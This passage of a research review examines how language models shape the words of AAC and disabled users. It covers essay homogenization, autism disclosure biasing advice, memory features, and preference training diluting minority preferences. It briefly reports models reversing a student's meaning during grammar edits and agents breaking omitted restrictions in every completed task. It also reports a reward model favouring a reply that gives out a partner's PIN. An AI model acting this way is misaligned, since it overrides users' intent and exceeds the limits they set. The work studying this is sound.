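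The best measurements of this effect come from people without any known communication disability. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 55 of them to a group that could use GPT-4o mini, and about half of that group relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without access to the model. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

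Participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weak opinions may have relied on it more, so the model may not have caused all of the difference. But the satisfaction finding is a warning for anyone testing AAC tools, because a user can be happy with a text that doesn't sound like them.

The researchers also had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models reduced pronoun use by 31 to 56%, which made the essays less personal.

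The models also received an expert's advice on improving each essay, and they changed the emotional tone even more without it. They changed the meaning most when Abdulhai and colleagues asked them to complete or expand a text, which is what an AAC tool does with keywords. A tool that writes ten words at a time has less room to change someone's argument, but it also has far less of the person's own text to follow.

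A model can also narrow a person's choices before they start to communicate. Minimally verbal autistic children sometimes use visual scene displays, which are photographs with areas that speak a word when touched, and somebody has to choose those words. In *Helping or Homogenizing?*, Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2025) had 16 trainee speech pathologists set up displays with and without suggestions from GPT-4o.

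With suggestions, the trainees worked faster and felt more confident, and the words they chose tended to suit the children's stage of development better. But their vocabularies were more alike, included too many items and offered fewer words for socializing. The trainees kept most of the suggestions and changed few. No children took part, so the effect on what they would say is unknown. Still, a child using one of these displays can select only the words someone put on it, whereas an adult can reject a suggested sentence they dislike.

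### Silence or somebody else's wording

The best argument for accepting a model's wording is that the person may otherwise say nothing, or let someone else answer. Requiring every word to be the user's own would hold AAC users to a standard that people don't apply to other conversations. The husband of one of Mao's participants helped her find words by asking questions such as "Do you mean chicken?", and her answer was still her own.

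When the husband offers "chicken", everyone at the table hears him and sees her nod or shake her head. But with an AAC tool, listeners usually hear only the finished sentence and attribute all of it to her. If she tells a doctor that the pain started on Monday, the doctor can't know that she entered only "pain" and "Monday", and that the model supplied "started" when she may have meant "stopped".

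Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and doubt words that are the user's own. Weinberg's friend wondered who was talking, even though Weinberg typed nearly everything himself. Frisch and colleagues warn that conversation partners may wrongly conclude that the AI controls the message. For people who already struggle to be treated as competent, that suspicion could do as much damage as a wrong sentence. Labeling every assisted sentence would therefore protect listeners but harm users.

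How much a model should be allowed to guess depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the user could correct it. A wrong guess in a greeting matters little, so speed can come first. Before the tool describes symptoms or agrees to treatment, it should confirm each fact it added, one at a time, for example by asking "Did the pain start on Monday?" with a picture of a calendar. This would take longer, but a doctor can wait more easily than friends who are joking together.

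The usual tests of AAC tools don't show whether they get this balance right. Researchers often measure words per minute while people copy set phrases, which makes errors easy to count but doesn't require people to put their own thoughts into words. Frisch and colleagues propose also asking users how well each sentence matched their intention, recording when they accept one that is only close enough, and having them review their own logs later. They haven't tested these methods, and reviewing a log would be hard for many people with aphasia. They also propose checking whether users achieved their goal, which would require less of them. For example, when one of Mao's participants wanted to order a veggie sandwich and the picture tool offered her a sandwich, a wrap and a burger, this test would have recorded whether she got the lunch she wanted.

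## Does it help to tell the model about a disability?

Some people tell a chatbot about their disability, hoping for answers that suit them better. Disclosure changes what models write, but often not in the way the user intended. Most of the evidence concerns autism and, to a lesser extent, ADHD. None of the experiments described here tested the effect of mentioning aphasia, a brain injury or dementia.

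### How "I am autistic" changes advice

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how disclosing autism affects advice about everyday dilemmas. They started from 12 stereotypes, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the introversion dilemma, a person who feels drained after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home. Six models then each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, making 120 scenarios per stereotype.

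The researchers first tested whether the stereotyped trait changed the models' advice. For example, they described the user as introverted in one set of prompts and extroverted in another, and compared the advice. The trait made a statistically significant difference in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Next they ran each scenario ten times with a statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times without one. The whole experiment produced 345,000 responses.

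They measured the effect of disclosure as a gap:

gap = |P1 − P2| / max(P1, P2)

P1 is the share of responses that recommended a given option when the user disclosed autism, and P2 is the share when the user did not. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the social invitation in 892 of 1,200 cases with disclosure (P1 = 0.743) and 186 of 1,200 without (P2 = 0.155). The gap, (P1 − P2) / P1, is therefore 0.79.

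The gap depends on whether one counts advice to decline or advice to join. Counting advice to join gives 0.70 for the same responses, so the plain percentages are easier to interpret. The table shows how often each model advised declining, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Nothing disclosed | "Autistic" | "Introverted", "shy" or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 74% | 56% |
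| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 77% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 84% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44% | 75% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 61% | 41% |

In five of the six models, the word "autistic" shifted the advice toward staying home more than "introverted" and its synonyms did. The models may have linked autism with something besides shyness, such as exhaustion or a general need for protection.

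Disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations, mostly toward the safer choice. DeepSeek-V3 recommended a familiar favorite over something new in 73% of cases with disclosure and 20% without. Llama 4 Scout recommended pursuing a romantic opportunity in 31% of cases with disclosure and 51% without. Disclosure had a smaller effect on advice about confronting someone, and little effect in scenarios about intelligence, honesty or meanness.

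These shifts often did not match the effect of the stereotyped trait. For example, DeepSeek-V3 recommended confrontation to 69% of users who called themselves "dangerous" and 62% of those who called themselves "calm", or similar words. When users disclosed autism, the rate fell from 67% to 57%, but it should have risen if the model had treated autistic users as dangerous.

Misconceptions about autism could explain some of the advice on relationships. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found that models from May 2025 were worse than people at recognizing myths about autism. The models rejected well-known medical myths but did less well on myths about whether autistic people feel love, want friends or have empathy. That fits the dating results, but doesn't show that these misconceptions caused them.

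Wohn's team required the models to choose option A or B. In an ordinary chat, a model might have suggested going for one drink and leaving early. The scenarios were also invented. Developers have since replaced all six models, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the newer ones, so the percentages describe models from 2024 and 2025.

### Protective or patronizing?

Wohn, who is autistic, also interviewed 11 autistic adults aged 22 to 65. Each saw three charts of the results and three pairs of ordinary replies, with one reply in each pair written with disclosure and one without. The participants disagreed about whether the cautious advice was good. One was furious that a model discouraged someone from asking out a potential partner and said such advice could do real harm, while another thought it made sense. A third said of the advice, "it's keeping you safe.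 It's not helping you be you." A fourth appreciated the caution because they did not want anyone to push them into burnout.

Wohn and colleagues call this the "safety-opportunity paradox". Sometimes the same person found one cautious answer helpful and another patronizing. The word "autistic" isn't enough for a model to resolve this, because the user could be close to burnout, or lonely and looking for encouragement.

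Several participants thought the charts showed condescension, but judged the model less harshly after reading its reasons. One had expected a condescending explanation but found that it expressed concern for the person's comfort. However, a sympathetic explanation for one answer doesn't justify the overall pattern. Someone who often asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about invitations would have been advised to decline about three times in four after disclosing autism, instead of about one time in six. Each answer might have seemed considerate, and the user would have had no way to see that disclosure had changed the advice.

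Participants also noticed changes in style after disclosure. Many liked that the replies were more specific and gave them definite things to do, but others found them colder or thought they treated autism as an illness. These opinions rest on a few examples the researchers picked. Some of the harshest critics still saw value in disclosure, and only one participant said they would not disclose autism when asking for personal advice. Another planned to tell ChatGPT about their autism as soon as the interview was over.

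### Do the answers become simpler?

A model might also simplify its answer when a user mentions a disability. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 questions from ten fields, including physics, law and medicine. Five open-weight models answered each question without a disclosure and with each of 26 disclosures. Some disclosures were a single sentence, such as "I have ADHD" or "I am nonverbal and use AAC." Others came up in an earlier exchange on a different subject.

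In one example, a user asked how to set up a screen reader for code, then asked for a derivation of the Black-Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. The model left out the mathematics, compared options to insurance and offered to go into more detail. Without the earlier exchange about screen readers, it derived the equation step by step. Screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud, so the user didn't need the simpler answer.

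The study's main scores are weaker evidence than this example suggests, because they count losses but not gains. For technical vocabulary, the formula is:

loss = max(0, 1 − density with disclosure / density without)

If the first answer has ten technical terms per 100 words and the second has eight, the loss is 0.2. If the second has twelve, the loss is zero, even though the answer became more technical. Models vary their wording from one run to the next, so comparing pairs of answers without any disclosure would usually produce an average loss above zero. The study generated one answer per condition, so its results mix the effect of disclosure with this variation. The average overall content loss of 0.34 therefore can't be read as the amount of knowledge the models withheld.

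Reading level is a fairer measure because it counts changes in both directions. It fell from a US school grade of 12.7 to 11.8. That suggests some simplification, though a few of the longer disclosures also mentioned a preference for plain or structured help.

Disclosing a cognitive condition, such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia, did not reduce technical content any more clearly than disclosing a sensory or physical one. It did make the answers sound slightly more like a teacher's, with more analogies and phrases such as "simply put", but the same preferences for plain language could explain this. In a separate evaluation, 100 students and professionals compared pairs of answers and chose the one given without a disclosure in 82.4% of trials. Their choices can't show which answer would suit a person with an intellectual disability, who might want the simpler one.

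Upadhyay and colleagues also found that newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, can oversimplify. But they tried only prompts that had already produced large effects in the open models, so their results don't show how often newer models do this.

*On Speakers' Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots* compared neurodivergent personas who disclosed their identity with personas who masked it. The researchers built the personas from public Instagram comments. The models wrote stories and dialogues for them and answered questions using retrieved documents, though some models refused to respond. Simple classifiers could detect from the output whether the persona had disclosed, and the biases were stronger when the disclosure was more explicit.

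A detectable difference is not necessarily harmful, since a reply that follows a stated preference should also look different. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) adds the caution that when a model changes a text under an autistic persona, the change may come from the persona or from the model's tendency to alter whatever it rewrites. A comparison with an unrelated persona would help separate the two.

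### Giving the model instructions as well

A user or developer can tell the model what to do about a disability instead of leaving it to infer this. NDBench, the test presented in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three conditions: no system prompt, a system prompt describing a neurodivergent user, and a system prompt with both the description and four instructions. The test used 24 questions and four user profiles (autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD), producing 576 outputs.

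Some questions invited advice to mask, or hide neurodivergent traits. In one, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Two language models scored every output from 0 to 4 for how much it encouraged masking. The table shows the average scores.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Profile only | 0.58 | 0.76 |
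| Profile and instructions | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The profile made almost no difference, while the instructions reduced the scores by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5. (Elsewhere the paper gives final scores of 0.29 and 0.40, which would be reductions of almost half for both.) However, one of the instructions was not to advise the user to mask, act neurotypical or "seem normal". The improvement is therefore stronger evidence that the models followed an instruction than that they understood neurodivergent users.

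Advice to mask also counts as harmful in the scoring, even when the user asks for it. With the instructions, one model answered the question about the boss by offering to help the user work out what the boss means. That could be more useful than a list of ways to look normal. But if a user has weighed the risks and wants to blend in for one important meeting, the model would dispute their goal.

In the "profile only" condition, the profile gave the user's traits and preferences for format, detail and tone as well as a diagnosis, so NDBench can't show what a bare "I have ADHD" would do. The models did adapt to the profile. They used more headings, and words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per response to fewer than one for every two responses. This suggests that models pick up preferences about style but don't infer from them that the user would rather not be advised to mask.

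The two scoring models reached the paper's agreement threshold of 0.67 on only two of the six measures of harm: encouragement of masking and how well the reply acknowledged the user's experience. The paper's text gives their agreement on these as 0.835 and 0.735, while its table gives 0.808 and 0.700, but both pairs are above the threshold, so the same results count as reliable. The paper takes low scores for infantilizing and stereotyping as a sign that these problems are uncommon, but the scoring models agreed too poorly on those measures to support that.

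### Training a model on a communication profile

A profile can leave out the diagnosis. In *ATTUNE*, Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues describe seven preferences, each rated from 1 to 5: literal language, length, metaphor, visual complexity, pace, how openly the model names emotions, and how far it avoids telling the user what to do. The software turns any rating other than the neutral 3 into an instruction. For example, a high rating for literal language becomes an instruction to speak directly and avoid idioms. For every user, the software also instructs the model not to advise masking.

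The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,447 examples. For 903 of these, they took Reddit posts, guessed each writer's profile from keywords, and had the model itself write the answers. When they checked a sample, half the guesses were right. The other 544 examples came from a collection of sentences that experts had labeled for prejudice against autistic people.

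Four profiles and ten questions under four conditions gave 160 responses, which a language model scored from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Clarity | Helpfulness | Respect for autonomy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 3.05 | 4.29 | 3.31 | 3.67 |
| Profile | 3.35 | 3.19 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| Profile, no masking advice | 3.27 | 3.15 | 3.61 | 3.32 |
| Same prompt after fine-tuning | 3.52 | 3.29 | 3.66 | 3.58 |

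Helpfulness dropped when the profile instructions were added, and fine-tuning recovered little of the loss. Muniganti and colleagues argue that the measure favors long answers, which could overwhelm someone who wants a slow pace and simple formatting. That is plausible, but some of the short answers left out a lot. When one user asked about their rights to accommodations at work, the two-sentence reply named Britain's Equality Act and said the user could ask for reasonable adjustments. The original model had explained the law at length. A short answer that offered more detail would have been easy to read and still given the user a way to learn more, and the researchers suggest something similar.

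Another user asked how to handle a job interview, and the fine-tuned model replied only with a question about which part felt most challenging. That reply was meant for someone who finds direct instructions hard to tolerate. It might not suit the autistic Reddit user whose mind went blank when a chatbot kept asking questions.

No autistic people tested the system or helped to design it. The study shows that a small model can follow several communication preferences at once, but not that anyone would prefer the result. The proposed controls may be its most practical feature. They would let users change one preference for a single conversation, for example to get a longer answer without more complicated formatting.

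### When the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots now save information from one conversation to use in later ones. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell chatbots. Most had physical or sensory disabilities or chronic illnesses. Only a few reported attention-related, cognitive or communication disabilities, so the findings may not apply to most of the users discussed in earlier sections.

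Seven participants welcomed the memory feature because it saved them from repeating themselves. One, who is blind and reported cognitive and attention-related disabilities, did not want to keep reminding ChatGPT that they couldn't see. Taheri and colleagues point out that for people who type slowly, memory is an accessibility feature, not just a convenience. This should also hold for someone with aphasia, for whom every extra sentence takes effort, and for someone with a memory impairment who may forget what they have already told the chatbot.

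But the saved information also turned up where it didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Afterward, whenever the chatbot suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap. The participant gave up correcting it and scrolled past the line. Another participant did research for clients, and the chatbot began to treat a client's details as the participant's own. If a chatbot saved a wrong guess about what a person with aphasia meant, that error could also carry over into later conversations.

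Chatbots also failed to use what participants told them about their disabilities. A participant with spinal muscular atrophy, who cannot stand, told the chatbot about the condition, but it still warned them not to stand up too quickly.

Six participants found it easier to disclose a disability to a chatbot than to people, mainly because it would not judge them. Three thought more about the company that stores the conversations, and they disclosed less. One participant had written their disability into the chatbot's permanent instructions. After the company that makes the chatbot quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether anyone had looked at their chat history. There is no evidence that anyone had, but the participant had no way to check.

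Users may not know what a chatbot has saved. Taheri's team cites an analysis of 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the memories without being asked, and over a third of the users had health information in theirs. One of Taheri's own participants learned only during the interview that chatbots have memories.

Of the eight participants who discussed choosing message by message what the chatbot should save, four rejected the idea. One said they couldn't predict when a fact would be relevant. Others wanted to see what the chatbot had stored, set a time limit, or keep separate memories for separate purposes. One suggested that the chatbot show when it was using something from an earlier conversation and why. This might work better than a settings page for people with memory problems, because they would see the information when they could still correct it.

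### A diagnosis, a trait or a need

When asked what they had told a chatbot about their disability, half of Taheri's participants first described an instruction instead of a diagnosis. One had told the chatbot to avoid extra punctuation because a screen reader would read it aloud. Another asked for constructive feedback and mentioned an anxiety disorder only when sharing their own writing, not when formatting a bibliography. Several of Wohn's interviewees also preferred to describe relevant traits instead of saying "I am autistic".

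Traits and needs are different, though. Suppose an autistic man wants advice about a colleague's farewell party. In this invented example, he could put it in three ways:

- **A diagnosis:** "I'm autistic. Should I go?"
- **A trait:** "I have poor social skills. Should I go?"
- **A need:** "I want to go, but noise wears me out after an hour. Give me a plan in five short steps."

The third version includes what he wants to do, what could get in the way and what kind of answer he can use. This leaves less room for an answer based on the assumption that he would be happier at home.

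Wohn's results suggest that naming a trait can be riskier than naming a diagnosis. One set of scenarios asked whether to comfort an upset friend or refer them to a therapist. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended comforting the friend about 65% of the time, whether or not users said they were autistic, but only 35% of the time when they said they had poor social skills or a similar trait. Recommending a therapist might be sensible for a user who wants to avoid the conversation, but it would discourage a user who wants to get better at such conversations.

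The case for stating a need is reasonable but incomplete. NDBench and ATTUNE show that models can follow requests about format and style, and a request gives the model less information to stereotype from. However, nobody appears to have given a current model separate versions of the same question, stating a diagnosis, a trait or a need, and then asked disabled users which answer served them best. Stating a need also doesn't guarantee that the model will take it into account. One of Taheri's participants had described their wheelchair and eye tracker in the chatbot's instructions and still received suggestions they couldn't use.

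The answer to a question about a medicine, a benefit claim or legal protection may depend on the diagnosis. A diagnosis can also be easier to give than a list of what would help. A man with aphasia may manage to type "I have aphasia", or copy it from a card, when he couldn't write such a list. Someone who is unaware of the effects of a brain injury may not know what to ask for.

A speech therapist or relative could help such users save a few standing instructions, such as "Use short sentences. Ask one question at a time. Check what I meant." The user should be able to change these, since a helper may ask for simpler answers than the user wants. Leaving out the word "aphasia" would protect the user's privacy only partly, because anyone who read the instructions could probably guess that the user had some difficulty with language.

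## Does training toward preferred answers disadvantage these users?

A user can tell a chatbot to write short sentences and check its guesses, but someone who doesn't gets the model's default behavior. Preference training, in which developers tune a model toward the answers that raters choose, shapes much of that default. If few raters have aphasia, a brain injury or ADHD, the training may produce chatbots that better suit people without these conditions. Nobody appears to have tested this whole idea, but researchers have tested parts of it.

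| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Few raters have conditions that affect how they communicate. | Nobody has published a count. |
| Raters see tidy prompts and prefer complete, polished answers. | Ratings favor lists, but there is little evidence on untidy prompts. |
| The reward model learns these preferences. | Tests of open reward models confirm this and show that they exaggerate some preferences. |
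| The tuned chatbot guesses instead of asking, and its replies suit the majority. | Chatbots rarely ask, but preference training explains only part of this. |
| Disabled users lose more from this than other people do. | Nobody has measured it. |

The claim that training toward preferred answers disadvantages disabled users in particular needs separate evidence. A chatbot that guesses too readily might serve everyone equally badly, and some disabled users may like the same polished answers that raters do.

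### How a majority's taste becomes a score

A rater typically reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means raters are equally likely to choose either answer, a gap of 1 means they choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

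Suppose the prompt is a question about a new medicine. In this invented example, answer A is six polished paragraphs, and answer B is two short sentences followed by a question about which medicine the person means. Most raters, 95% of them, choose A 80% of the time. The other 5% find long text hard to use and choose A only 10% of the time. The pooled rate is:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765

The gap that predicts this rate is ln(0.765 / 0.235), or about 1.18. The reward model would have learned a gap of 1.39 from the majority alone and −2.20, a strong preference for B, from the minority alone. The pooled score therefore barely reflects the minority's preference. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would only make the estimate of 1.18 more precise. The two answers would tie only if the minority made up about 43% of the raters.

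The next stage can widen the difference. Developers tune the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the standard theory, this multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((rA − rB) / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot was initially equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, it ends up writing A 76.5% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds exceed 100,000 to 1, so the chatbot would almost never write B, even though nearly a quarter of the ratings favored it. Real training may stop well short of this limit, but it still shifts the odds toward A.

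Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the same formula, so it dilutes a minority's preference in the same way.

However, a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. It could learn to favor short replies and questions after fragmented messages if its training data included such messages and ratings from people who write them. In the example, both groups rated answers to the same prompt, so the reward model could not use the prompt to determine which group's preferences to apply.

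### Who the raters are and what they choose

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that there is little public information about who rates most of these datasets. ADHD, autism and dyslexia are common enough that some raters must have them. Aphasia is probably much rarer among raters, because the work consists of reading and comparing texts.

Recruitment rules can also exclude people. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues hired online workers to compare answers. For most of the comparisons, the workers had to be fluent in English, have an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier jobs and pass a test. According to the instructions, the task was expected to take three to four minutes, and the researchers could not accept submissions without a detailed written justification. Someone with aphasia might know at once which answer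 was easier to use and still be unable to meet these conditions. These ratings were for a study, but developers of commercial chatbots who used similar rules would exclude the same people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. These preferences are modest, and the answers in the pairs also differed in other ways.

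Training data can discourage questions too. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched the popular dataset UltraFeedback and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Another language model rated the answers, so the ratings aren't evidence that people dislike questions. The search also counted every question, including closing offers of more help. A chatbot trained on this data would still learn that questions tend to lower its score.

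A rating may not express a firm preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 19.9% unless the raters with the most pairs were far more consistent than the others.

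Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often make up an opinion when asked, using whatever stands out at that moment. A rater notices headings and a confident tone at a glance, but can't see as readily whether an answer helps a person take the right tablets, and never has to find out. So even the majority in the invented example might not want the long answer if they had to act on it.

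### What the reward model exaggerates

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models favor length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness more than people do. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one of these features while changing as little else as possible. Four open reward models scored the original and rewritten answers, and three people compared each pair in a sample of 100 pairs per feature.

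The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. The preference for lists therefore seems to come mostly from people. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time because they favored these features much more than people did. Across all five features, they disagreed in 39.4% of cases.

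Jargon and vague claims are particularly bad for readers with aphasia, but most people in this study didn't want them either. This complicates the idea that the majority gets its way at a minority's expense. Here the reward model works badly for everybody, though the harm may be greater for people who read with difficulty.

Developers can correct some of this. The researchers trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer contained extra jargon, vagueness or another of the features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the models now favored lists less than people did. Each correction moves the scores toward the judgment of most raters, so it can't recover a preference that only a few raters have.

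For three of the five features, including length and structure, the researchers used only grammatical, single-sentence questions ending in a question mark. The results therefore don't show how raters or reward models judge replies to a message such as "He book table".

The nearest evidence on unusual wording concerns dialect, so it applies to disability only by analogy. Mire and colleagues used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from mainstream American English into African American Language. They then checked how often 17 reward models still scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

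In one example, the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model correctly scored a refusal higher for the original question, but after the translation it gave a higher score to an answer that gave the PIN as "1234". The models also scored replies in mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

The results were mixed for human-written texts. Slightly more models preferred the African American version than the mainstream one, though these texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt. African American Language also has a consistent grammar that its speakers share, whereas the omissions in aphasic speech vary from sentence to sentence. The study is not enough to predict how reward models handle aphasia. The same method would work with fragments, but nobody seems to have tried it.

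### Does preference training make models ask less?

Shaikh and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 written conversations in which one person taught English, offered emotional support or asked for a charitable donation. For each message that person wrote, GPT-3.5 wrote its own for the same point in the conversation. GPT-4 then labeled the human and machine messages for three kinds of grounding: follow-up questions, acknowledgments and clarifying questions. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human messages to contain one of these.

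The researchers then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it on the emotional support conversations. The table shows how often each kind of grounding appeared.

| Writer | Follow-up question | Acknowledgment | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral after instruction tuning | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after preference training | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

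In this comparison, only follow-up questions became less common after preference training, although according to the paper's abstract such training reduces grounding. Acknowledgments increased, and clarifying questions were too rare for the difference to mean much. Clarifying questions were already rare before preference training, so skipping it would not have produced a model that checks what people mean.

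The timing of the model's grounding clearly got worse. The researchers measured how well it coincided with the human writer's, and this agreement declined for all three kinds of grounding as preference training went on. They found a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human ratings. DPO reduced the frequency of grounding by an average of 12.1% but reduced agreement with people by 42.5%. A badly timed question is a particular problem for someone who finds every reply an effort, because it uses up a turn without clearing anything up.

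When instructed to ask follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 included one in 42% of its messages, up from 11% and well above the human rate, but it still timed them poorly.

These conversations were role-played. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, later examined real ones from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. The chatbots asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, while users asked for it in 6% of theirs.

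However, the human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The tasks differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but a low rate alone doesn't prove that a chatbot asks too little. Two other measures are more informative. Chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected the chatbots in 18% of turns and the human assistants in 3%.

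Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of conversations showed a sign of misunderstanding, such as a correction or restatement, at the first opportunity. After one such sign, the user's next message contained another 30% of the time. People who can correct a chatbot quickly may get past this, but someone with aphasia may need several minutes to write each correction.

Shaikh and colleagues turned some of the WildChat prompts into a test called Rifts, in which a model has to decide whether to clarify, follow up or just answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five other models averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

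The test may exaggerate the problem. A program predicted from the opening message what each user would do next, and the researchers assumed that the chatbot should have asked first about any request the user was likely to add. In one such prompt, the user wants a name of up to five letters for a technical blog. Many people would rather see a few names than answer a question. For people who have trouble finding words, reacting to examples is also easier than describing a preference.

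### Do newer models ask?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models fail to notice ambiguity or notice it and answer anyway. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One asked who played Annie, without specifying the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models had to answer the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

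These figures probably overstate the gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged them from asking. Su and Cardie plausibly blame training that rewards direct answers, but they didn't compare any model before and after that training. The newest model they tested was GPT-4.1, from 2025.

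*AM-Bench* (October 2026), by Huang, Li and colleagues, tests more recent models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers wrote complete instructions for 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or preparing a sales report. They then removed the goal, the background information or the restrictions, or made them ambiguous. GLM-5.3, two versions of GPT-5.6 and two of DeepSeek V4 attempted every task with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

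When instructions were incomplete, the agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. On average, the choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, so a developer may be able to make a system ask more often without retraining the model. This also means tests of a finished product can't show how much of its behavior comes from preference training.

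When the instructions left out the goal, the agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs, compared with 76.5% with full instructions. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate without the goal to 36.6%. When the instructions left out a restriction, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the restriction in every task they completed. A person who loses track and forgets to mention a restriction could receive work that looks complete but violates that restriction. These figures come from computer tasks with instructions that the researchers had edited, so they don't apply directly to conversations.

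### Training a model to ask

Training can also encourage models to ask questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) taught Mistral 7B to do this through simulated conversations. One model played a user with a specific background and tastes, such as someone who wants a pasta recipe and doesn't eat meat. Mistral asked up to three questions without seeing the user's profile, which GPT-4 was given to write an ideal answer.

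For each combination of user and task, the researchers generated ten conversations and kept the one after which the original Mistral gave the ideal answer the highest probability. They trained Mistral on the questions in those conversations, then repeated the process. Early on, training only on questions made the model worse at answering, so they also trained it on its own answers. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

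Newer methods also teach a model when not to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that prompts alone made models either question every request or ask things too vague to help. Their training method scores each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. It separately rewards the model for asking when a request is ambiguous and for answering when the request is clear. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases.

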